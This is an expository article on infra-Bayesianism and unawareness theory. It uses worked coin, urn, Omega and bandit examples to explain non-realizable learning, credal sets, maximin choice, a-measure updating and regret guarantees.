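# Infra-Bayesianism and unawareness theory as treatments of unknown possibilities

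## Two ways a possibility can be missing from an agent's beliefs

Infra-Bayesianism and unawareness theory are two mathematical treatments of agents that do not know every way their world could turn out. An agent here is anything that holds beliefs and uses them to choose between options, such as a person, a firm or a learning program. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of learning for agents that have no hypothesis describing the world exactly. Unawareness theory, which studies agents to whom some possibility has never occurred, is older. Economists, logicians and philosophers have worked on it since at least the 1980s. Both theories depart from the standard Bayesian model of belief and choice.

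### The standard model

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and an agent may bet on each flip. The model starts with a state space, the set of mutually exclusive ways the world could be that the model distinguishes. For a single flip the states are heads and tails; for fifteen flips they are the 32,768 possible sequences. An act is an option, described by its consequence in each state. For example, the act "a dollar on heads" wins a dollar if the coin shows heads and loses a dollar if it shows tails. The agent also has a prior, a probability distribution that expresses its beliefs before it sees any flips. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2014) traces the usual rule of choice to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 work. Under this rule, the agent weights the utility of each consequence of an act by the probability of its state, adds up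 the results, and chooses the act with the highest total.

To learn about the coin, the agent needs hypotheses about it. A hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the environment that a learner can entertain. The natural class here has one member for every possible bias, and each member has the coin landing heads with the same fixed chance on every flip, independently of the other flips. Bayesian updating multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the result, then rescales the weights so that they again sum to one:

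P(hypothesis | result) = P(result | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(result)

If the agent starts with equal weight on every bias, its predictions follow Laplace's rule of succession. After n flips with h heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). This probability is 1/2 before the first flip and 4/5 if the first three flips all land heads. If the coin does have a fixed bias, the probability converges to that bias as the flips continue.

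### A coin that fits no hypothesis

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the motivation for infra-Bayesianism, describes a coin that this agent predicts badly. The coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, then 4 heads, then 8 tails, with each block twice as long as the one before. After 15 flips the agent has seen 5 heads and 10 tails, and Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 65%. The next 16 flips are all heads. The agent makes a similar mistake at the end of every block.

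| Flips so far | Heads | Tails | Favoured result under Laplace's rule | Next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 2 | heads, 2/3 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | tails, 11/17 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | heads, 2/3 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | tails, 43/65 | 64 heads |

The agent's predictions do not improve with more flips. It goes on favouring tails through the first 5 of the 16 heads, then heads through the first 11 of the 32 tails, then tails through the first 21 of the 64 heads. Yet it grows more confident in its estimate of the bias. After 1,023 flips the estimate is about 1/3, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. After 2,047 flips it is about 2/3, with a smaller standard deviation.

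The agent could conceive of everything that happened in this run. The first 15 flips are one of its 32,768 states, and its prior gave that state a probability of 1/48,048, which is small but ordinary for one particular sequence. However, the agent has no hypothesis under which the blocks are anything other than luck.

A learning problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class describes the true environment exactly, and non-realizable if none does. If the problem is realizable and the prior gives the true hypothesis any positive weight, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins ensures that a Bayesian agent's predictions eventually match what happens under the policy it follows. The theorem does not apply to non-realizable problems, but how badly the agent does on them varies. If the coin had alternated between heads and tails, the same agent would have settled on 1/2, which misdescribes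 the coin but is the best hypothesis in its class.

One guarantee survives. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of its own environment, treats the hypotheses as experts and the weights as the agent's trust in them. If we score each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the Bayesian never falls behind any expert by more than a fixed amount, which depends only on that expert's starting weight. For example, an expert with a prior weight of 1/8 can get at most three bits ahead. This protects the agent when one of the experts is good, but with the doubling blocks every fixed bias predicts badly, so keeping up with the best of them helps little. Demski and Garrabrant list what else can go wrong: beliefs that oscillate forever (as they do here), probabilities that do not match frequencies,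 arbitrarily bad estimates of averages, and mistaken conclusions about causes.

Adding the doubling-block pattern to the class solves the problem for this coin but not for others. Any probability distribution can give positive weight to only countably many infinite sequences, and there are uncountably many, so every prior gives some coin's sequence zero weight. For a practical agent, size is a more pressing problem. If the agent is part of the world, an exact model of the world must include an exact model of the agent, which alone would take up as much room as the agent has. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. It treats the environment as a universal computer that runs on local rules, such as Conway's Game of Life, and the agent as an automaton that occupies a finite portion of it. Such an environment necessarily has more capacity than any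 agent inside it, so enlarging the agent never closes the gap. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the post with which Appel (as Diffractor) and Kosoy launched the theory, makes the argument in terms of computation. It argues that if the environment is harder to compute than the learning algorithm, the algorithm cannot use a hypothesis that describes the environment perfectly, and that a world containing the agent, and perhaps other agents more complex than it, is such an environment.

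The argument is not conclusive, since Demski and Garrabrant themselves allow that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. But Bayesian updating needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation, and an agent cannot get that probability from a hypothesis whose consequences it cannot compute. A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* raised a sharper objection, with a case in which the learner need not compute its hypotheses. An unknown function assigns a number to every network of points. The learner knows only that the function returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another or the size of the largest group with no connections among them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can identify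 the function with one query, by submitting a network in which every point connects to every other. The first function returns the number of points, and the second returns 1. The reply in the same discussion conceded the example but called such cases contrived. It seems extremely implausible that someone could write down a class of hypotheses that a learner can feasibly learn and that also contains an exact description of the universe. This is not a proof, but it is a reasonable judgement, and the case for studying non-realizable problems requires nothing more.

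### A coin that lands on its edge

If an ordinary coin lands on its edge on the sixteenth flip, the result is outside the agent's state space, which contains only heads and tails. Every hypothesis in the agent's class divides a total probability of one between those two results, so P(edge | hypothesis) is undefined and the agent can't apply the updating formula. The agent's acts don't cover the result either. "A dollar on heads" specifies a consequence for heads and a consequence for tails, but doesn't specify who gets the dollar if the coin lands on its edge.

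With the doubling blocks, the agent could keep updating, but its predictions were bad. Here updating stops because the state space itself is missing a possibility. More hypotheses about sequences of heads and tails would not add that possibility.

Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all, which is different from considering it and doubting it, even to the point of giving it probability zero. Svetlova and van Elst, following the economist Burkhard Schipper, reject probability zero as a representation of unawareness because someone who says she gives an event probability zero because she is unaware of it has, in saying so, thought of the event. Suppose an agent is offered a ticket that pays a hundred dollars if the coin lands on its edge. An agent that has considered the edge and dismissed it will quote a price, perhaps of nothing. If the agent had never thought of the edge,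 it cannot have had a price ready, and the offer itself makes it aware of the possibility, so any price it then names no longer reflects unawareness.

That change is an instance of awareness growth, the addition of new states, distinctions, acts or consequences to an agent's model. Seeing the coin on its edge brings about the same change as hearing the offer. Bayesian updating alone cannot produce it, because updating only redistributes probability among states already on the list. The agent has to extend the list, rewrite its bets to cover the new state, and find a way to assign probabilities to the enlarged set. It also could not have prepared by deciding in advance what to do after every possible observation. Demski and Garrabrant remark that decision theories that work this way make sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, and that a realistic agent must be able to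 think of new possibilities as it goes.

### Ambiguity, and an urn

Ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight), is a third kind of ignorance that is easily confused with these two. An agent facing ambiguity knows the possibilities but assigns no single probability to them. Infra-Bayesianism uses tools developed to study ambiguity.

The standard illustration comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg 1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Each of four bets pays $100 if the ball is one of certain colours and nothing otherwise.

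| The bet pays on | Expected value, over all possible urns | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| black | from $0 to $66.67 | $0 |
| red or yellow | from $33.33 to $100 | $33.33 |
| black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, but also prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. He questioned people informally rather than running a controlled experiment, though he noted that many who answered this way, including Savage, stood by their choices after reflection. No single probability distribution fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black, while the second requires the opposite, because both of its bets include yellow.

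A set of distributions does fit the common answers. Red has probability 1/3 in every possible urn, while black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3 and yellow has the rest. These distributions form a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents one belief state. (A set is convex if any mixture of two members is also a member, and closed if it includes its limiting cases, such as the urn with no black balls.) *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), a learning theory paper, gives the same definition but also requires the set to be nonempty. The lower expectation of an act is its smallest expected value over all the distributions in the credal set, and the maximin rule is to choose the act with the highest lower expectation. Under this rule, red beats black and black-or-yellow beats red-or-yellow, as the last column of the table shows.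 The rule uses the worst distribution rather than the worst outcome. Ellsberg pointed out that all four bets have the same worst outcome, winning nothing, so a rule based only on outcomes could not rank them.

The maximin rule has a foundation of the same type as Savage's. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1989, proved that an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when the agent behaves as if it had a utility function and a closed convex set of priors and ranked acts by their lowest expected utility over that set. Savage's theory requires an agent to keep its ranking of two acts when it mixes both with any third act, but these axioms require this only when the third act's consequence is certain. They also add a condition called uncertainty aversion, under which mixing two equally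 good acts never makes the agent worse off. In the urn example, mixing can make the agent better off. Bets on black and on yellow each have a lower expectation of zero, but if a fair coin decides which of the two to place, the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains, and the lower expectation rises to $33.33.

Ambiguity can occur without either of the problems in the coin example. A person at the urn knows all three colours, and the actual mix of balls is among the mixes she considers possible. The agent that bets on the doubling blocks has no ambiguity, since it assigns one exact probability before every flip. Nobody at the urn has reason to suspect that a colour is missing from the list until a green ball comes out.

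Every distribution in the credal set divides all its probability among red, black and yellow, so even the worst of them gives none to the green ball. Svetlova and van Elst criticize the economic literature on sets of priors in general for changing how the agent weighs the states on its list while assuming that the list is complete. Infra-Bayesianism uses credal sets and the maximin rule for a purpose that Gilboa and Schmeidler did not have in mind. It lets a hypothesis be a set of distributions that specifies some regularity in the environment, such as every second digit being a zero, and leaves the rest open. A learner can then be right about part of a world too complex for it to describe in full. This adapts tools made for the urn to environments like the doubling blocks. Does it also handle the coin on its edge?

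## How infra-Bayesian agents represent, choose and update

### Hypotheses that leave things open

An imprecise hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that have a stated property. Diffractor and Vanessa use the example "every other bit is a 0", for which the set contains every distribution that gives this property probability one. The remaining bits are fair coin flips in one distribution, all 1s in another, and the binary digits of pi in a third. Any mixture of two distributions that guarantee the zeros also guarantees them, so the set is convex, and it is a credal set like the one for the urn.

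An imprecise hypothesis can also limit a probability to a range without specifying its exact value. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of a single yes-or-no event. A Bayesian assigns the event one probability, while an imprecise hypothesis assigns it an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

The coin with the doubling blocks has a property of this kind. New blocks begin at flips 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so every flip whose number is not a power of two matches the flip before it. An agent with that hypothesis can predict 11 of the first 15 flips and 1,013 of the first 1,023, and it makes no claim about the others. The hypothesis would still be correct if someone chose the face of each new block by a method too complicated for the agent to compute. Someone still has to put the property into the hypothesis class, but they don't have to describe that method.

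Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, asked why a Bayesian could not spread probability over all the members of such a set. Kosoy replied that the result would still be a single distribution, with definite predictions about the bits the hypothesis was supposed to leave open. A Bayesian limited to distributions it can compute is in effect certain that the whole world has low computational complexity, which Kosoy called a dogmatic belief. The set avoids this because it includes distributions no agent could compute, and the agent never has to pick one of them. It only needs the smallest expected value over the set, which is easy to find for a bet on one of the guaranteed zeros.

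The difference between leaving a bit's probability unspecified and setting it at one half matters most when someone offers a bet on the bit. A Bayesian who sets it at one half will accept any bet at slightly favourable odds, while an infra-Bayesian agent that leaves it unspecified will decline. Declining is wise if the person offering the bet knows more about the bit than the agent does.

Kosoy first developed these sets, then called incomplete models, for agents that only observe a sequence and forecast it. Such an agent starts with a countable list of properties, and its predictions come to respect every property on the list that the true sequence has. Appel set out to write a short summary of this work, found that the mathematics was flawed, and spent five months with Kosoy on what became the 2020 posts. The idea of representing beliefs as sets of distributions came from an existing field,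 imprecise probability. Kosoy described the main novelty as the connection to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. The notation in the 2020 posts is now out of date, and they direct newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025). The article with the doubling-block coin is the first part of Gelb's series.

### A prior over imprecise hypotheses

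At the level of whole hypotheses, infra-Bayesianism keeps the ordinary prior, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Let f be the payoff of an act in every possible history, and let E₁[f], E₂[f] and so on be its lower expectations under the various hypotheses. The value of the act is their weighted sum:

V(f) = w₁E₁[f] + w₂E₂[f] + …

Suppose an agent gives weight 0.6 to the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0, and weight 0.4 to the hypothesis that every odd-numbered bit is 1. A ticket pays a dollar if bit 2 is 0. Its lower expectation is $1 under the hypothesis about even bits and zero under the hypothesis about odd bits, since that set includes distributions in which bit 2 is certainly 1. The ticket is worth 60 cents to the agent. A ticket that pays a dollar if bit 2 is 1 has a lower expectation of zero under both hypotheses, so it is worth nothing. The agent's prices for the two tickets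 add up to 60 cents, whereas a Bayesian's would add up to a dollar. The 40-cent difference comes from the 0.4 weight on the hypothesis about odd bits, which doesn't constrain bit 2.

Kosoy described an equivalent calculation, which takes one distribution from each hypothesis, averages them using the prior weights, and collects all the averages that can arise this way. These averages form a single credal set, in which the probability that bit 2 is 0 runs from 0.6 to 1. The set's lower expectations are the same weighted sums.

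A hypothesis affects the agent's choice only if, under it, the options differ in lower expectation, the expected utility they guarantee. If a hypothesis predicts a meteor strike the agent can't avert and gives every option the same lower expectation, it adds the same constant to all of them and doesn't change the choice.

### Choosing against the worst case

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent will do after every possible history of actions and observations. An environment supplies the probability of each observation, given the history up to that point. Together they determine a distribution over complete histories and therefore an expected utility. If the agent has a single imprecise hypothesis, consisting of a set B of environments, the maximin rule selects the policy

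π* = argmax_π min_{e ∈ B} E[U | π, e]

With a prior over several hypotheses, the agent maximizes the weighted sum of these minima.

Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst environment in the set. Murphy stands for the "min" in the formula, and the theory doesn't assume that such an adversary exists. If nothing hostile chooses the environment, the agent usually does better than its lower expectation, and it never does worse in expectation as long as the true environment is in the set.

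Different sets of environments can amount to the same hypothesis. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a set contains one environment that always produces outcome 0 and one that always produces outcome 1. Adding an environment in which the outcome equals the action makes no difference, because whichever action the agent takes, the new environment behaves like one of the old ones. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore define a hypothesis by the set of distributions over histories that could result from following each policy.

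In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb uses a bet to illustrate the advantage of the maximin rule. There are two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. Omega, which is good at predicting both the true answers and the agent's reply to each question, chooses which one to ask. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. It wins $1.10 if it is right and loses $1 if it is wrong.

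Bob is a Bayesian with one joint distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his reply has no influence on the true answer. Each question looks like an even chance to him, so a bet seems worth 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, and he accepts. However, he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can ask him one he gets wrong. His actual expected result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 per round.

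Suspecting that Omega selects its questions carefully would not protect Bob. If he thinks Omega prefers questions whose answer is no, he will bet on no, and Omega will foresee this and choose a question whose answer is yes. Under any single distribution, either yes or no has a probability of at least one half once the question is known, so a bet on the likelier answer always seems to be worth at least five cents. Bob is vulnerable because he assumes this distribution stays the same whatever he plans to reply. Gelb notes that he could avoid the problem by giving up this causal assumption, but only by believing in an odd causal structure. In this story that belief would be close to the truth, since Omega does select the question by predicting the reply.

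Gelb calls the arrangement a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look fair in advance but together guarantee a loss. Bob still wins a quarter of the rounds, so he is sure to lose only in the long run.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains all the distributions that Bob could have chosen from. They agree that the four pairs of answers are equally likely but differ in how Omega selects the question. If she plans to bet on yes whichever question she gets, the worst distribution for her is this one:

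| True answers to A and B | Question Omega asks | Result of betting yes |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | either | +$1.10 |
| yes, no | B | −$1 |
| no, yes | A | −$1 |
| no, no | either | −$1 |

The expected loss is $0.475, the same as Bob's. Every other plan that bets on both questions has the same worst-case expected loss. Betting on A but declining B is slightly worse. If Omega asks A only when Ingrid's bet on it is wrong, she loses a dollar half the time and never wins, so her expected loss is $0.50. Declining both is worth zero under every distribution in the set, so under the maximin rule she declines both.

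This result holds only if Ingrid cannot randomize in secret. If she chose each reply with a fair coin flip that Omega could not predict, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and her lower expectation would be five cents. Gelb's example excludes this by making Omega good at predicting replies. Diffractor and Vanessa exclude it more generally by considering only deterministic policies and treating any random number generator as part of the environment, where it could be biased or insecure.

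Ingrid's caution costs her money if nobody is trying to exploit her. Suppose she also gives weight w to a harmless hypothesis, under which Omega picks the question at random and a bet is worth five cents. She then accepts only if 0.05w > 0.475(1 − w), which requires w to be more than about 90%.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Kosoy's solution leaves the prediction unspecified and gives the agent infinite reward if the prediction is wrong. The worst case is therefore always a correct prediction, so the agent takes only the closed box.

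### Weights and minima in an experiment

The formalism lets a modeller treat an unknown by assigning probabilities to the alternatives or by assuming the worst of them. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian learner that can combine the two. They tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine.

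In one test, arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, and an adversary may choose them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It does so even if arm 1 has paid better for a long time, because nothing in its hypothesis connects past payouts to future ones. The Bayesian agents in this test did worse in their worst case, but each started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted ranges would also have chosen arm 2, so this comparison is weak evidence for the maximin rule.

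A more informative test has two arms, one that gives a reward with probability 0.7 and one with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. The world is either "safe" or "risky", and in a risky world the agent also has some chance of losing 1,000 when it pulls the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but took the worst case over whether the world was safe or risky. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, here the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

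| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action with the highest expected reward. With an accurate prior, such an agent does as well as the infra-Bayesian one in risky worlds and far better in safe ones. The infra-Bayesian agent does better when the Bayesian's prior greatly underestimates the danger. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret equals that of pulling the worse arm 99 times, at 0.4 per pull. It learned which arm gave the higher reward, then avoided that arm because of a trap that was almost never there. Putting a prior weight on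 safe worlds would have reduced this regret, but the modeller took the worst case to avoid choosing such a weight.

### Why separate updates fail

An agent could choose its whole policy in advance and follow it, as Kosoy mentions, without ever needing to update. If it instead decides as it goes, its later decisions should agree with the policy it would have chosen at the start. This requirement, called dynamic consistency, means that a plan judged best in advance is still judged best after the observations it covers.

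The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in it. Diffractor and Vanessa show with two imaginary environments that this violates dynamic consistency. In both of them a fair coin lands, the agent sees it, and the agent says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, the agent gets 1 if it names the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and assigns no probabilities to the two. Its four possible plans have these expected rewards:

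| Says on heads | Says on tails | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is always to say "tails". If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule removes the tails branch from each environment and changes nothing else, because heads had a probability of one half in both. Saying "heads" would now earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so the lower expectation of each reply is 0. The agent preferred "tails" in advance, by 0.5 to 0.25, but is now indifferent.

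The preference disappeared because the plan was a hedge. An agent that always says "tails" earns nothing on heads in COPY, but its reward of 1 on tails makes up for this. REVERSE HEADS offers only 0.5 on tails, so earning nothing on heads would be worst there. When the agent updates each distribution separately, it no longer accounts for these differences in the tails reward.

The remedy is to keep a record of what each environment would have paid on tails. The agent planned to say "tails" there, which contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts as offsets, and multiplying the rewards on heads by their probability of one half, gives the following values:

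| Reply on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

These are the values the agent calculated in advance, so it still prefers to say "tails".

The offsets depend on the agent's plan for the branch that did not happen, so the right reply to heads depends on what the agent would have said on tails. If the agent had foolishly planned to say "heads" on tails, the offset would be 0 for COPY and still 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. On seeing heads, it would then do better to say "heads", with a lower expectation of 0.25 rather than 0.

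Infra-Bayesianism evaluates the plan as a whole, so the tails branch still affects the decision after the coin has landed heads. It does this partly because its regret guarantees compare the learner's total reward with what was achievable from the start. An agent that cares only about what can still happen has no reason to prefer either reply. But if it breaks the tie by saying "heads", its behaviour as a whole guarantees only 0.25, when it could have guaranteed 0.5.

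### The update rule

The agent also needs to record how probable each environment made the observation. In the coin example this was one half in both environments, but it can differ. Diffractor and Vanessa consider two distributions that gave the observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. If the agent updates each separately, it treats them equally afterwards, even though the first gave the observation fifty times the probability. Multiplying the remaining payoffs by 0.5 and 0.01 preserves this difference.

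Without offsets, this scaling would be harmful, because payoffs multiplied by 0.01 are tiny and the minimum would usually fall on the distribution that predicted badly. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's plan would have earned 0.6 in the other branches under both distributions. The offsets are then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the good predictor and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 for the bad one. Depending on what the agent does next, its value can range from 0.3 to 0.8 under the good predictor, but only from 0.594 to 0.604 under the bad one. The bad predictor can still cap the lower expectation, but the agent's options all have nearly the same value under it.

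An a-measure (short for "affine measure") combines a probability distribution μ over histories with the two numbers that the agent has to carry along. Aryal and colleagues write it as (λμ, b), where the scale λ and the offset b are both at least zero. Its value for a payoff function f is

a(f) = λE_μ[f] + b

An infradistribution is a nonempty, closed and convex set of a-measures that meets some further conditions. The lower expectation of f is the smallest value of a(f) over the set. The set must include every a-measure that could be added without changing any lower expectation, so that two sets which always lead to the same choices count as one. If the payoff is 0 in every history, or 1 in every history, the lower expectation must equal that payoff. The full definition has other technical conditions, and allows measures with negative parts if the offset is large enough to compensate. A credal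 set is the simplest case, in which every distribution has a scale of 1 and an offset of 0.

When the agent makes an observation, let L be 1 for histories that are consistent with it and 0 for all others. Let g be the payoff that the agent's plan would have earned in the histories that are now ruled out. The update changes each a-measure as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

The first entry is the part of μ that lies in the remaining histories. The second is the offset plus the expected payoff from the excluded histories. The agent then renormalizes by subtracting the lower expectation of a constant payoff of 0 from every offset, then dividing all the scales and offsets by the difference between the lower expectations of constant payoffs of 1 and 0.

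In the coin example, the update leaves COPY with a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS with a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.25. A constant payoff of 0 then has a lower expectation of 0.25, and a constant payoff of 1 has a lower expectation of 0.75. Renormalizing subtracts 0.25 from both offsets, then divides the scales and offsets by 0.5. Both scales become 1, and the offsets become 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" then has a lower expectation of 0.5, and saying "heads" has a lower expectation of 0. Renormalizing preserves the order of the values because it shifts and stretches them all in the same way.

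If the agent starts with a single probability distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option and renormalizing removes it, so the agent does ordinary Bayesian updating. Aryal and colleagues checked this by running their agent alongside a Bayesian one on four two-armed bandits. Given the same hypotheses and random seeds, the two agents behaved identically.

An agent with a prior over several hypotheses also updates their weights by an analogue of Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the difference between two lower expectations, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Both expectations assume the payoff g in histories the observation rules out, but in the remaining histories one assumes a payoff of 1 and the other 0. This difference equals the probability of the observation when the hypothesis is an ordinary probability distribution. For an imprecise hypothesis,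 it measures how much the guaranteed value depends on what happens after the observation.

Since g appears in these formulas, an infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs after an observation depend on what it wants and on what it had planned to do. A Bayesian agent can update first and decide later what to pursue. An infra-Bayesian agent gives up this separation of beliefs from goals to keep its update rule consistent. The loss is modest for a learner with a fixed reward, but it would be a greater problem for someone who wanted to give an agent's beliefs to another agent with different aims.

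Kosoy prefers another description of the same objects, in which an infradistribution is a rule that assigns an expected value to every payoff function. For an ordinary probability distribution this rule is linear, so the expected value of an average of two payoffs is the average of their expected values. For an infradistribution the rule only has to be concave, so the value of the average can be higher, as it is when a coin flip decides between betting on black and betting on yellow at the urn. The rule must also be monotonic, meaning that if one payoff function is at least as high as another in every history, its expected value is at least as high too. Legendre–Fenchel duality translates between this description and the one using a-measures.

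The update can fail in the same way as Bayes' rule. If every a-measure in the set gives the observation a probability of zero, all the scales fall to zero and constant payoffs of 0 and 1 have the same lower expectation, so renormalizing means dividing by zero. If an agent's histories consist only of heads and tails, it can't even begin to update on a coin landing on its edge. No choice of L represents that observation, because L, μ and g are defined only on histories that the agent's model already contains.

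## What infra-Bayesian agents are guaranteed and what they must assume

If one of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses is true, the agent's predictions come to match the truth. The corresponding result for infra-Bayesian agents is about reward. If one of the agent's imprecise hypotheses is true, the agent's average reward will be at least the highest average that any policy can guarantee under that hypothesis, minus an error that shrinks over time. The strength of this guarantee depends on which hypotheses the agent has and how long it runs.

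### What makes an imprecise hypothesis true

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), worked this out for slot machines. Each arm has a fixed credal set of distributions over outcomes. The learner knows which assignments of sets to arms are possible, but not which one is correct. Kosoy also describes the problem as a zero-sum game in which the learner picks an arm each round and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set. The learner is compared against the value of this game, which is what the best arm pays on average if the adversary always picks the worst distribution for it.

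Suppose each of two arms pays $1 or nothing. Under hypothesis A, arm 1 pays with probability at least 0.6 and arm 2 may do anything. Under hypothesis B, the arms are swapped. Both games have a value of $0.60 per round. An agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true can play the arm with the better average so far and try the other at longer and longer intervals. If A is true, the adversary can make arm 2 pay well for a while to attract the agent and then stop. But every pull that pays nothing lowers arm 2's average, and the agent switches once that average falls below arm 1's, which settles at $0.60 or more. The agent therefore earns about $0.60 per round or better, apart from its occasional trials. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, uses this argument to show that an agent can learn any countable class of such bandit hypotheses.

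Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, generalize the setting. The agent knows its set of actions, the set of possible observations, and a reward function r(a, o) with values between 0 and 1. A model M gives a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations for each action a. The environment θ gives one distribution over observations for each action, and this distribution can depend on the whole history h so far. The environment is consistent with the model if

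θ(h)(a) ∈ M(a) for every history h and every action a

A model is true if the actual environment is consistent with it. Several models can be true at once, since an arm that pays at least 60% of the time also pays at least half the time. The environment doesn't have to settle into a pattern, and it can react to anything the agent has done. One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well its own movements and the objects it handles, but the people around it may change their behaviour in response to it in ways that only a set of distributions can cover.

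The guaranteed value of a model is the highest lower expectation that any action has under it:

V(M) = max over a of min over μ ∈ M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)]

Regret over T rounds is the gap between T times this value and the reward the agent can expect, in the worst environment consistent with M:

Reg(M, T) = max over θ consistent with M of { T × V(M) − E[total reward] }

This benchmark is lower than the usual one, which is the expected total for someone who knows the true world. In the trap bandit of Aryal and colleagues, the better arm might carry a small chance of losing 1,000. Against the usual benchmark, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in mostly safe worlds was 39.6. That figure fits a run of 100 pulls in which the agent pulled the better arm once and the worse arm 99 times, for an expected total of 0.7 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.4. But the agent's hypotheses left open whether the better arm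 was trapped, so under them the agent was guaranteed only the worse arm's 0.3 per pull, or 30 in total. Measured against that value, the agent has no regret and finishes 0.4 ahead, although it earned less than half of the 70 available in a safe world.

Appel and Kosoy chose the lower benchmark because, on some problems, no algorithm could in practice meet the common higher one, which compares the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight. They cite a family of problems with adversarial transitions in which regret against that higher benchmark must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

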